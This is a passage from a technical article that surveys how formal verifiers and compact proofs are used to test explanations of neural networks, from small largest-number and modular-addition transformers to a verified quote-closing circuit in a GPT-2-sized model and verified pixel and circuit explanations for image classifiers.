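Even here, the proofs don't use everything people learned. The researchers saw that attention rises almost in a straight line with the size of the number, which is probably the first thing anyone would mention when explaining the network, but none of the proofs needed this fact. The program reads the attention scores from the weights and checks that they are high enough. The explanation mainly showed people which cases they could group together with little downside. Gross told Filan that he would first set a budget, such as computation that grows with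 the square of the number of values, and then try to capture as much of the network's behaviour as possible within it.

Gross and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations give better guarantees. Some proofs replace the attention table with its main pattern, which is more accurate for some networks than others. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose tables were closer to the pattern. In the type of proof where the trend was clearest, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

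Across all the types of proof together, however, more understanding was associated with worse guarantees, as the table shows. Gross and colleagues explain that more compression usually loses more information, even if the explanation is good. They expect guarantees to improve as explanations do. For now, brute force gives the highest guarantee for a network this small, and it takes about a minute.

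The operation counts leave out the work of finding the explanation and the proof. Gross told Filan that this is deliberate, because a proof counts as compact if it is quick to check, however hard it was to find. But the straightforward way to find the best gaps for the sub-cubic proof takes longer than the brute-force proof, although the researchers think it would be easy to speed up. If people count all the work, the explanation is worthwhile only when brute force is impossible or when they can reuse the proof for many networks. Both conditions held for the lists of 20 numbers.

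Gross and colleagues compared their proofs with brute force and with one another, but not with the kind of solver that checked the aircraft networks. Gross nevertheless told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is "in some sense" as hard as understanding the network. The aircraft networks are a counterexample unless "reasonable" excludes proofs that take hours. But they had only five inputs, and each property covered a limited range of those inputs, so they don't show what a solver could do when a proof has to cover every list of 20 numbers.

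Proofs can also help people understand a network, as Filan suggested in his original post. If replacing a component with its average barely weakens a proof, that component can't matter much. Gross and colleagues used this reasoning to confirm that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. They acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights.

### Small errors that add up in the worst case

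The main obstacle to shorter proofs was noise, meaning small leftover effects with no pattern anyone could identify. Suppose a hundred such effects each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the total is usually around 1 in size. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which would make the total 10 in size. Ruling this out requires either calculating the actual total, which takes the work the proof was meant to avoid, or finding a reason why the effects cancel. There may be no such reason if they cancel only by chance.

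The attention table shows how quickly the problem grows. The network computes this table by multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). To save work, the program can split each matrix into its main patterns and a small remainder, and calculate an upper limit on how much the product of the four remainders could matter. Gross and colleagues tried this in several ways on one network. For comparison, moving from one number to the next changes the same quantity by about 7.

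| How the program limits the effect of the remainders | Largest possible effect | Equivalent in steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplies out some of them | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Uses the most that each matrix can stretch its input | 43 | 6 |
| Works through the matrices one at a time, without multiplying them out | 97 | 14 |
| Uses only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

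The true effect is too small to reverse the order of two numbers, but with a limit of 97, the program can't rule out that the network attends more to 40 than to 50. With a limit of 2,732, it can't even rule out that the network attends more to 0 than to 63. Replacing methods that need more computation with the one that gives 97 reduces the average guarantee from 67.5% to 31.6%.

The remainders still contain some undiscovered structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random ones, the largest effect was usually about 1.3, well below the actual 1.85. The structure makes the errors larger than chance would, so finding it might not help the proof.

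This network has one layer and multiplies only four matrices to calculate its attention scores. Large language models have dozens of layers, and errors from one layer pass through all the later ones. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation a person could follow of why the errors stay small. If they are right, even someone who fully understood such a network might be unable to write a short proof about it.

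### Two explanations of the same networks

Over time, Gross became less interested in obtaining proofs and more interested in using them to grade explanations. He told Filan that this would be especially useful if AI systems produced the explanations. A plausible description of what a unit does is hard to evaluate, but a program can measure how long a proof is and how much it guarantees.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs in this way to compare competing explanations. Their networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the one that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Two earlier teams had reverse engineered such networks and reached different conclusions. Chughtai and colleagues thought the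 networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, while Stander and colleagues thought the networks rely on families of related rearrangements called cosets.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In a typical circuit, the network has learned five evenly spaced points on a four-dimensional sphere, and rearranging the objects amounts to swapping these points. Each hidden unit handles one pair of points, and a complete circuit has at least one unit for each of the 25 pairs. The score of a possible answer therefore depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. If the network followed this description perfectly and gave the right answer for one pair of rearrangements, it would give the right answer for all 14,400 pairs.

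The proof turns this description into a surrogate, an idealised network that follows it exactly. The program runs the surrogate once to find how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong one. It then calculates, for each pair of rearrangements, how much the real network could reduce that lead. Where some of the lead is certain to remain, the real network must also be right. The proof therefore bounds the difference between the surrogate and the real network, which most methods for extracting trees and programs do not do.

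Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and calculated a guarantee for each.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New explanation, only the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | |
| Explanation based on cosets | 0% | |

The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but about half of the networks got one close to 100% and most of the others got 0%. Many of the networks for which the proof failed differed from the explanation in one of two ways. For example, some circuits lacked units for certain pairs of points. The figure of 91.7% makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers identified these differences by studying those same networks. But they did learn from the failures that they understood only about half of their networks.

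The usual tests of explanations were less informative. Stander and colleagues altered parts of the networks to see whether the effects matched their coset explanation, and the results seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which that explanation couldn't be right, and the results still seemed to support it.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one, even 0%, is only weak evidence against it. People have to turn an informal explanation into a precise calculation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset proof may have assumed the worst more often than necessary. They also say that the coset explanation contains true observations about the networks.

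### Explaining a layer of ReLUs

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLUs, which are a main source of difficulty for verifiers. Gross told Filan that the non-linear parts of a network also seem to be the hardest to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with 512 ReLUs that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained what goes into the layer of ReLUs and what comes out, but had checked what happens in between only by running the layer on all the inputs.

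The network represents numbers as angles, so that going past 58 brings it back to 0, as on a clock face. For inputs a and b, it has to give the highest score to the answer c that equals a + b on this clock. The quantity cos(k(a + b − c)) does this, since a cosine is highest when its angle is zero. Here k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the clock, and the network uses a handful of different values of k. Yip and colleagues noticed that the same quantity appears in a formula for the area under a curve:

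∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The usual way to estimate such an area is to add up many thin rectangles, and this turns out to be what the layer does. Each ReLU contributes one rectangle at its own angle φ. Two patterns in the weights support this explanation. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and each unit's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle, as the formula requires.

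The explanation also makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without running the layer on every input. A curve's height can't change much across a thin rectangle unless the curve is steep. This curve's steepness has a known limit, so the widths of the rectangles determine how wrong their total can be. The amount of computation this takes grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Yip and colleagues found that the explanation holds for another 150 transformers.

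The guarantee is much weaker than the one for the model that finds the largest number. Yip and colleagues call a limit on the error meaningful if it is smaller than the average size of the area being estimated. Such a limit shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer, but it doesn't prove that the network gives the right answer for any particular sum.

### How far the method is from realistic models

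Each of these networks has a single layer of attention or ReLUs and performs a task with an exact mathematical definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four ways of explaining networks and consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations. They also say that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where noise is a greater problem because the network uses the same units for many purposes.

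One response is to change the network. Gross described projects to Filan in which researchers train a network a little further to suppress its noise, so that it matches its explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a paper on this approach by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross as forthcoming. Like training a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs, this replaces the original network with one that is easier to verify. But what looks like noise in one circuit may be the useful output of another, in which case removing it would damage the network. For such cases, Gross suggested rearranging the network so that its circuits avoid interference systematically rather than by luck.

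Another project aims to produce the explanations automatically. It uses crosscoders, which are small networks trained to describe the activity in all of a larger network's layers as a combination of a few features from a long list. A program can calculate how accurate the larger network would be if this description were perfect, then try to put a limit on how much the description's errors could affect the result. Tracing those errors through the network separately for every input would save no computation, so the proof has to treat the features one at a time. This works only if the features' effects mostly add up without changing one another. Gross was still working on this when he spoke to Filan in March 2025.

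Gross said he hadn't found a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest number, is less hopeful. ARC welcomes the research as a starting point, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal." ARC is trying to replace worst-case limits with estimates.

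## A quote-closing circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

Most language models have many layers and learn from ordinary text, so nobody can state their task as exactly as "name the largest number in the list". Researchers who want proofs about such models usually start with one simple behaviour and its circuit, the part of the network they think produces it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, chose the closing of quotation marks. In the programming language Python, quoted text has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

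Somani, an independent researcher, published the work in May 2026 and revised it in July. In the revised version, a circuit in a transformer the size of GPT-2 passes four formal checks on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. He built this circuit by replacing two parts of the model with short programs, after failing to find one in the original model.

### Four properties of a circuit

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes which earlier tokens to take information from and what to pass on. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

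To extract a circuit, Somani treats the model as a set of components joined by connections. He keeps some connections, sets the contribution of all the others to zero, and runs what is left. He then compares only the output scores for a single quote and a double quote, and takes the token with the higher score as the circuit's answer.

| Property | What it requires of the quote circuit |
|---|---|
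| Agreement | On every prompt in the domain, the circuit chooses the same quote as a reference program that looks up the opening quote |
| Indifference to irrelevant changes | If two prompts differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the words inside the quotes, the circuit gives both the same answer |
| Necessity of each connection | Removing any single connection from the circuit changes its answer to at least one prompt |
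| Robustness | Small changes to the numbers the circuit has computed just before the output step never change its answer |

None of these four properties compares the circuit with the full model, so a circuit could have all of them and still be unfaithful to the model. Somani treats faithfulness as a separate condition. He says a circuit chosen because it does the task well should be called a task circuit, which may not reflect how the model does the task.

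### What defeats a direct encoding

Ideally, a solver would treat the prompt's tokens as unknowns and reason about all prompts at once, but two features of ordinary transformers make this very hard.

One is normalisation. Before each layer, a transformer takes the list of numbers at each position, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. This keeps training stable, but it makes each result depend on all the numbers in the list, through a square root and a division. The other is multiplication inside attention. The network multiplies a "query" from one position by a "key" from another to get an attention score, then multiplies the resulting attention by the information it moves.

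Somani replaced the troublesome operations. Ordinary attention uses exponentials to turn scores into percentages. He replaced it with sparsemax attention, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the rest add up to 1. For the scores 1.2, 0.6 and −1, sparsemax subtracts 0.4 and gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, whereas ordinary attention gives about 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. Solvers can handle sparsemax because it consists of straight-line pieces. Somani also replaced GPT-2's smooth units with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant and leave positive values unchanged.

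Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, had already used sparsemax to verify small transformers that warn drivers when their car is about to leave its lane. Their networks were about as accurate as ones with ordinary attention. But sparsemax doesn't remove the multiplications in attention, so the solver had to handle quadratic constraints, which are much harder than linear ones.

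Replacing normalisation worsened the model's predictions more than replacing any other operation. A language model's loss falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Somani's ordinary GPT-2-sized model had a loss of 3.134, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 23. A perplexity of 23 is the uncertainty of a choice among 23 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose to about 24 with sparsemax and to about 28 with a substitute for normalisation that Somani designed for solvers.

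The revised version instead removes normalisation, following *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the standard deviation in trained GPT-2 models with a fixed number, its average. Replacing it everywhere at once ruins a model, so they replaced it in one place at a time and trained the model a little more after each step. For the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by about 0.03. Somani's removal took 1.3 billion tokens of further training and raised the loss by 0.0087, which increased perplexity by less than 1%.

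Removing normalisation also helps people who study the model by hand. A common shortcut for estimating each attention head's direct contribution to the output was off by 49% on average in the original small GPT-2, and became exact without normalisation. A second shortcut did not improve, though researchers had expected it to. Baroni and colleagues also found that, on one collection of texts, the largest model's median loss barely changed but its mean loss jumped from 2.4 to 130, because the model had become severely overconfident about a handful of texts.

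Even with all these changes, Somani could not verify a GPT-2-sized circuit directly. The method worked only on a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. He extracted a circuit of three connections for quotes and one of six for a similar task with square and curly brackets, and proved all four properties for each over 128 inputs. He notes that checking agreement hardly needs a solver here, since anyone can run the circuit on 128 inputs.

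### How far the last numbers can move

Robustness is different, because even for a single prompt it covers infinitely many cases. Without normalisation, it comes down to one division.

At the end, the model holds a list of numbers r. To score a token, it multiplies each number in r by a corresponding weight and adds up the results. The weights for one token form that token's output vector. Let u be the output vector for the correct quote and v the one for the wrong quote. The correct quote's lead is then a linear model of r, whose weights are the differences between u and v. As with any linear model, changing every number by up to ε can reduce the result by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is the L1 distance between u and v. The answer is therefore safe as long as ε is below

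radius = margin ÷ L1 distance between the output vectors,

where the margin is the correct quote's lead before any change. To take made-up numbers, if the margin is 0.6 and the L1 distance is 40, the radius is 0.6 ÷ 40 = 0.015. No change of less than 0.015 to each number can reverse the answer. The limit is also exact, because moving every number by 0.015 in the worst direction produces a tie.

The rule fails if a normalisation step comes just before the output, because changing one number rescales all the others. Somani's solver-friendly substitute for this step behaves like a set of straight-line pieces, and his verifier could prove robustness only if all permitted changes stayed within one piece. In one retrained network, the verifier returned "unknown" for half the inputs for each task because they lay too close to a border between pieces, although nobody found a change that reversed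 an answer. This problem did not occur in a network without normalisation.

The rule is of little use for new prompts, because a different prompt can change the final numbers by far more than 0.015, and the proof doesn't cover changes that large.

### One wrong prompt in 256

Somani next searched the GPT-2-sized model for small circuits that close quotes and brackets. A program generated the prompts from templates without using the model's answers. He selected each circuit on one set of prompts and tested it on a fresh set. He used each set as a test only once, so he couldn't keep adjusting a circuit until it passed.

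The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 fresh prompts, and the next one on 255 of 256. The quote circuit passed both times. Because the bracket circuits kept failing narrowly, Somani changed his rule for selecting circuits, and fixed the new rule in advance. He now preferred the circuit with the largest margin on its worst prompt, rather than the smallest circuit. The next bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it contained all 144 heads. This time the quote circuit failed, getting 511 of 512 prompts right, and the search ended.

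Getting 255 of 256 prompts right would be an excellent result by the usual standards of interpretability research, but a single counterexample rules out a proof. The quote circuit's two early successes are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a circuit that fails on one prompt in 200 still has about a 28% chance of getting 256 random prompts right.

A circuit with all 144 heads is a poor explanation because it includes every attention head in the model. A better method might still find a small exact circuit, but the search result is consistent with what Gross and colleagues suspected about noise in their much smaller networks. The parts outside a circuit may each contribute very little and still decide the answer when the margin between answers is small. An explanation that leaves them out will then be wrong on a few inputs, and nobody can use it to predict which ones.

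Somani also found such a gap with a surrogate. He trained a small ReLU network to imitate a quote-closing circuit derived from earlier research on sparse circuits, and searched for a short program with the same behaviour. The best candidate matched every example in the dataset, but the solver produced a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program closed this with a double quote, while the circuit used a single quote. Nobody would write such a text, but it shows that the circuit was not following the simple rule the examples suggested. For a bracket task, he found a program that matched the surrogate on the whole domain.

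### Building the circuit instead

The search found no small exact circuit in the model, so Somani inserted one by replacing two attention heads with what he calls program heads. A program head uses a short rule, instead of queries and keys, to determine which tokens it attends to. The rule can refer to particular tokens, positions, fixed distances between positions, and combinations of these. For example, it could make the head attend to the token that opened the quote. The head's weights still determine what information it passes on. Removing the queries and keys eliminates the products that slow down the solver.

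In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) also replaced heads with programs, but used a looser standard than Somani. They had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention of individual heads. In GPT-2, the best program's attention overlapped with the real head's by 69% on average. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Some of those heads did very little, however. In one of the models, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Somani accepts a program only if it gives exactly the right answers on the task. He uses overlap only as a clue, because different patterns of attention can lead to the same answer.

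A model usually needs some further training after such a change. In his smaller experiments, when he trained the whole network on the task, it could learn to solve the task without the program, which then had no effect on its answers. When he penalised the network for solving the task without the program, the computation sometimes moved to another head. He had to repeat the extraction and training until the network no longer bypassed the program.

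In the GPT-2-sized model, Somani trained only those weights inside the two program heads that determine what the heads pass on, and froze everything else. With both heads switched off, the model is therefore the same before and after training, so the training can't have created a new detour around them.

The resulting quote circuit has three connections. The verifier established all four properties for it on all 1,280 prompts used for selection and testing in the last round of the failed search. This took about 67 seconds, of which 16 went on simplifying the circuit's arithmetic once and the rest on going through the prompts. For each prompt, the program heads' rules determine where they attend, each leaky ReLU's known input determines which of its two linear pieces applies, and the two scores come out as exact fractions. Comparing the scores required no search by the solver and took no measurable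 time.

### A second route to the same answer

To check how much the whole model depends on the new circuit, Somani then switched off both program heads and ran the rest of the model on the 1,280 prompts. It still chose the right quote for 1,256 of them, or 98%. The original model therefore had at least one other way to close quotes, which remains in the modified model.

This is consistent with the proof that every connection is necessary, because that proof concerns the circuit on its own. With everything else set to zero, removing any connection breaks the circuit on at least one prompt. Inside the full model, removing the two program heads changes very little. The circuit is enough to produce the right answers, but the model could do without it for most prompts. Explaining the model's correct answers by the circuit alone would miss another mechanism that usually gives the same answer.

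Redundancy like this is common in language models and makes experiments that remove components hard to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated by increasing its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair isn't a reaction to the damage. Two components may already work against each other in the intact model, so removing one leaves the other unopposed.

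The proof is also narrow, as Somani states. It does not cover GPT-2, his own model before he replaced the heads, or prompts outside the list. He makes no claim about new prompts, and he has no unused prompts to test the circuit on because he used all 1,280 to build or check it. The proof covers only the three-connection circuit, so the rest of the model could still override it when all the parts run together. It also compares only the scores of the two quotes, so even within the circuit a third token might score higher than either. The proof does not account for rounding errors.

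### Transformers trained to have small circuits

Somani rebuilt two heads of a trained model. A more radical approach is to train the whole model to have small circuits from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has only a few connections.

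They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that still performed well when they replaced everything else with its average value. At the same overall loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

One task was to close quotes. The circuit has nine connections and implements an algorithm that a programmer might have written. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines whether the model predicts a single or double quote. The components involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the circuit's nine.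 Gao and colleagues hope this is few enough for people to find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, and a high average means that one list is inside another. Someone who knows this can predict that the model will fail on long lists, because the opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit produced a counterexample that tests on typical inputs could have missed. A verifier might have found it too, but only if somebody had included long lists in the domain.

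At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues can compensate by making the model larger, but their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Computer chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers, so they handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways to avoid the extra computation: extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models and finding more efficient training methods. In an early experiment with the first, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, together with translators between the two. When they changed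 the quote signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quote.

Even in these models, most weights don't have a simple explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up for about 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary model, Pythia-70m.

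Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by experiment but did not prove anything about them. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work and confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller and looked readable, but found that some did not match what the model was doing. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. All the sentences used to find the circuit had one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the 77 circuits that passed seem to have done this, because they were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been using the first name.

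The same researcher also invented a nonsense task, in which the correct word after a man's name was "is" and after a woman's name was "when". Although the model had never learned this task, the search found a circuit of about 30 units that did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real pronoun task. Normalisation is one reason such searches can mislead. Removing most of the model shrinks the numbers that reach the last normalisation step, which then magnifies whatever is left. A contribution that hardly mattered in the full model can therefore determine the circuit's answer. When the researcher kept the scaling fixed at its original level, the circuits that gave a comparable loss were much larger. The risk of misleading circuits is another reason to remove normalisation before extracting them, besides simplifying the solver's task.

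### Whether understanding did the work

At first, Somani's result seems to be a case where transparency made verification possible. He needed some understanding of how transformers close quotes to know that a head could do it by attending to the right token, and to choose which heads to replace. Once he had written that understanding as a rule, the proof took about a minute.

The circuit's construction relied on understanding how it works, but the checks hardly did. Agreement, indifference and necessity concern a finite list of prompts, so anyone can check them by running the circuit on each prompt, with and without each connection, even if nobody understands the circuit. A table that stored the right answer to each of the 1,280 prompts would pass the test of agreement. The robustness check covers infinitely many cases, but its rule depends only on the lack of normalisation before the output,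 so it would work for any behaviour of any model built this way, even if nobody understood the other layers. The proofs about the largest number did rely on understanding, because the program used the explanation to determine which lists it could treat together.

People could also have checked the original model without rebuilding it, by running it on the same 1,280 prompts and counting its mistakes. Rebuilding was needed only to get a small circuit that was exactly right. The original model apparently spreads the task over many components, and the sparse transformers suggest that training can prevent much of this spreading, though it takes far more compute. Replacing two heads takes much less compute but leaves the old, spread-out mechanism beside the new one. As a next step, Somani proposes moving a behaviour into a program more completely. He also points out that his verifier never has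 to handle the part of the model he left alone. The method might therefore work on ordinary models with ordinary attention, but he hasn't yet tried this.

A program head could still make understanding useful to the verifier. A rule such as "attend to the token that opened the quote" doesn't depend on any particular prompt, so it might support a proof that treats the words inside the quotes as unknown and covers every text of a certain form. Verification time would then no longer grow with the number of prompts. Jiang and colleagues have proved results of this kind about stand-alone transformer programs for texts of any length, but nobody has yet done so for a circuit inside a trained language model of this size.

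## Verifiers used to test explanations

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network on examples, which can mislead them. Somani's short program for closing quotes gave the right answer on every example in his dataset, but a solver found a text on which it failed. A verifier can compare an explanation with the network on every input in a region. Understanding a network helped people verify it in the proofs about the largest number, and verification can also help people decide which explanations to believe.

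### Proving which pixels matter

The simplest explanations pick out the parts of an input that led to one prediction, such as the pixels that made a classifier read an image as a 2. Popular tools estimate these parts by trying variations of the image. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) proves that the pixels it picks are sufficient, meaning that as long as they keep their values, changing any or all of the others by up to ε each can't alter the prediction.

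VeriX finds such a set by checking the pixels one at a time with a verifier. In an example with nine pixels, it first lets pixel 1 vary and uses the verifier to check whether the answer can change. It can't, so pixel 1 stays free, and VeriX frees pixels 2 and 3 in the same way. When it also frees pixel 4, the verifier finds an image with a different answer, so VeriX fixes pixel 4 again and adds it to the explanation. The final explanation contains pixels 4, 5 and 8. Each of these pixels comes with a counterexample showing how the answer could change if that pixel were free.

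These explanations can include pixels that people would ignore. A person recognises a handwritten 2 by its white strokes, but the explanation for one such image also contained black background pixels. Those pixels apparently had to stay black for the network to rule out a 0 or a 3.

For handwritten digits and an ε of 5%, VeriX's explanations contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took nearly three minutes each. Anchors, a sampling-based tool, took 13 seconds and gave explanations of 495 pixels. Wu and colleagues tested each Anchors explanation by keeping its pixels and replacing the rest with those of 1,000 other images, one image at a time. The answer stayed the same across all the replacements for only 37 of 100 explanations. This comparison favours VeriX because replacing the background is usually a much larger change than the 5% its guarantee covers.

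The explanation also depends on the verifier and on ε. With a faster, incomplete verifier, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, because VeriX has to keep every pixel that the verifier can't prove irrelevant. The larger explanations are still sufficient but may include irrelevant pixels. For one image of a 0, reducing ε to 1% left no pixels in the explanation, since no change that small could alter the answer.

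Checking one pixel at a time is slow, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many at once. Two pixels may each be safe to free alone but not together. For example, if the right answer leads by 1 point and each pixel can reduce the lead by up to 0.6, freeing both could erase it. FAME therefore uses linear bounds on how much each pixel can reduce the lead, and frees pixels only while the total stays within the lead. For one traffic-sign classifier, this took 7 seconds instead of 185 and gave slightly smaller explanations than an improved version of VeriX. The paper also reports the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image classifier. Boumazouza and colleagues note that an explanation is minimal only relative to the verifier used, since a stronger verifier might free more pixels.

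*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) saves time by using a much smaller surrogate network, built so that any set of features proved sufficient for the surrogate is also sufficient for the original.

### Joining a circuit to its network

A list of pixels shows what a prediction depends on, but not how the network computes it. Circuits are meant to show this, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check them. They put the full network and a copy of the circuit side by side, feed both the same image, and treat the pair as one larger network. They then ask α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the recent competitions, to prove that

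|circuit's score − network's score| ≤ δ

for every image in a region. The score is the one for the correct label, and the region contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of one of three given images. In the copy, everything outside the circuit outputs zero.

To find a circuit, a program starts with the full network and tries to remove each component in turn, from the last layers to the first, going ahead with a removal if what remains passes a test. The sampling version compares the scores on the three images only, while the verified version requires α,β-CROWN to prove that the limit holds for the whole region. Hadad and colleagues ran both versions at least 100 times per task and checked whether the sampled circuits also met the limit over the region.

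| Task | Components in network | Sampled circuits: average size | Verified circuits: average size | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 991 seconds |
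| Aircraft position on a taxiway (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

The components are single units for the digit task and filters for the other tasks. A filter responds to the same small pattern anywhere in an image. The TaxiNet network outputs an estimated position, so the verifier compares the two estimates.

All the verified circuits matched the network throughout the region, but this follows from how the program chose them. The failures of the sampled circuits are more informative because they show that a circuit can match a network on the images used to find it and stop matching after changes too small for a person to notice. However, sampling on three unaltered images is a weak test. A search that also tried adversarial examples would probably have found more robust circuits with a fraction of the computation a proof needs, though without a guarantee.

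The results also depend on what counts as agreement. The test on digits allowed the score to differ by up to 2 points. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to preserve half of the winning label's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. Under this criterion, the verified circuits had 12.0 units, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

Larger regions make the explanations worse. When ε for the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified circuits grew to an average of 29 of the network's 31 units, so they explain almost nothing. Some of those units may remain only because the verifier had 45 seconds for each question. The program can't remove a unit if the proof doesn't finish, so a weaker verifier gives a larger explanation, as with VeriX.

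### What replaces the missing parts, and what counts as minimal

Setting the rest of the network to zero is arbitrary because the removed components may never output zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues tried zeros and averages, but also tested a stricter requirement that the circuit's score stay close to the network's whatever values the removed components would take for any image in the region. This resembles the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used for the largest-number networks, but allows only values the network can produce for images in the region.

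Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero met this requirement, depending on the task. When the other components were set to averages instead, the range was 33% to 63%. The verified circuits all met it, again by construction. For the digits, they had 17 units, compared with 19 or 20 for the others, so a guarantee doesn't always require a larger circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also examined what it means for a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary. A common test is to remove each component separately and check that the circuit breaks, as Somani did with the connections of his quote circuit. They show with a small logic circuit that this isn't enough. Suppose a network should output the value of x₂, and a proposed circuit computes

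x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁.

The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is right. Removing any one of the three terms makes the answer wrong, so every term passes the test. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves only x₂, which is still right and much simpler.

The simple search avoids this problem if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Hadad and colleagues proved this for circuits that tolerate changes both to the image and to the removed components, under some further conditions. One demanding condition is that if two images produce certain values in different parts of the network, some image in the region must produce both sets of values together.

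When adding components never harms a circuit, researchers can also calculate a lower limit on its size. Removing certain whole groups of components breaks the network's behaviour. A valid circuit must contain at least one component from each of these groups, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. In some runs on single digits, the search found circuits of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work. This is a stronger claim than interpretability researchers can usually make, but it applies to only one image at a time, in a network of 31 units.

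In one case, the proof provided a clue to what a component does. For a photograph of a bird, the verified circuit had a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. The adversarial change to the photograph was concentrated below the bird, and this filter was the only one of the verified circuit's four first-layer filters that responded positively in that area. Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may help to stabilise the signal.

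### Feature dictionaries for language models

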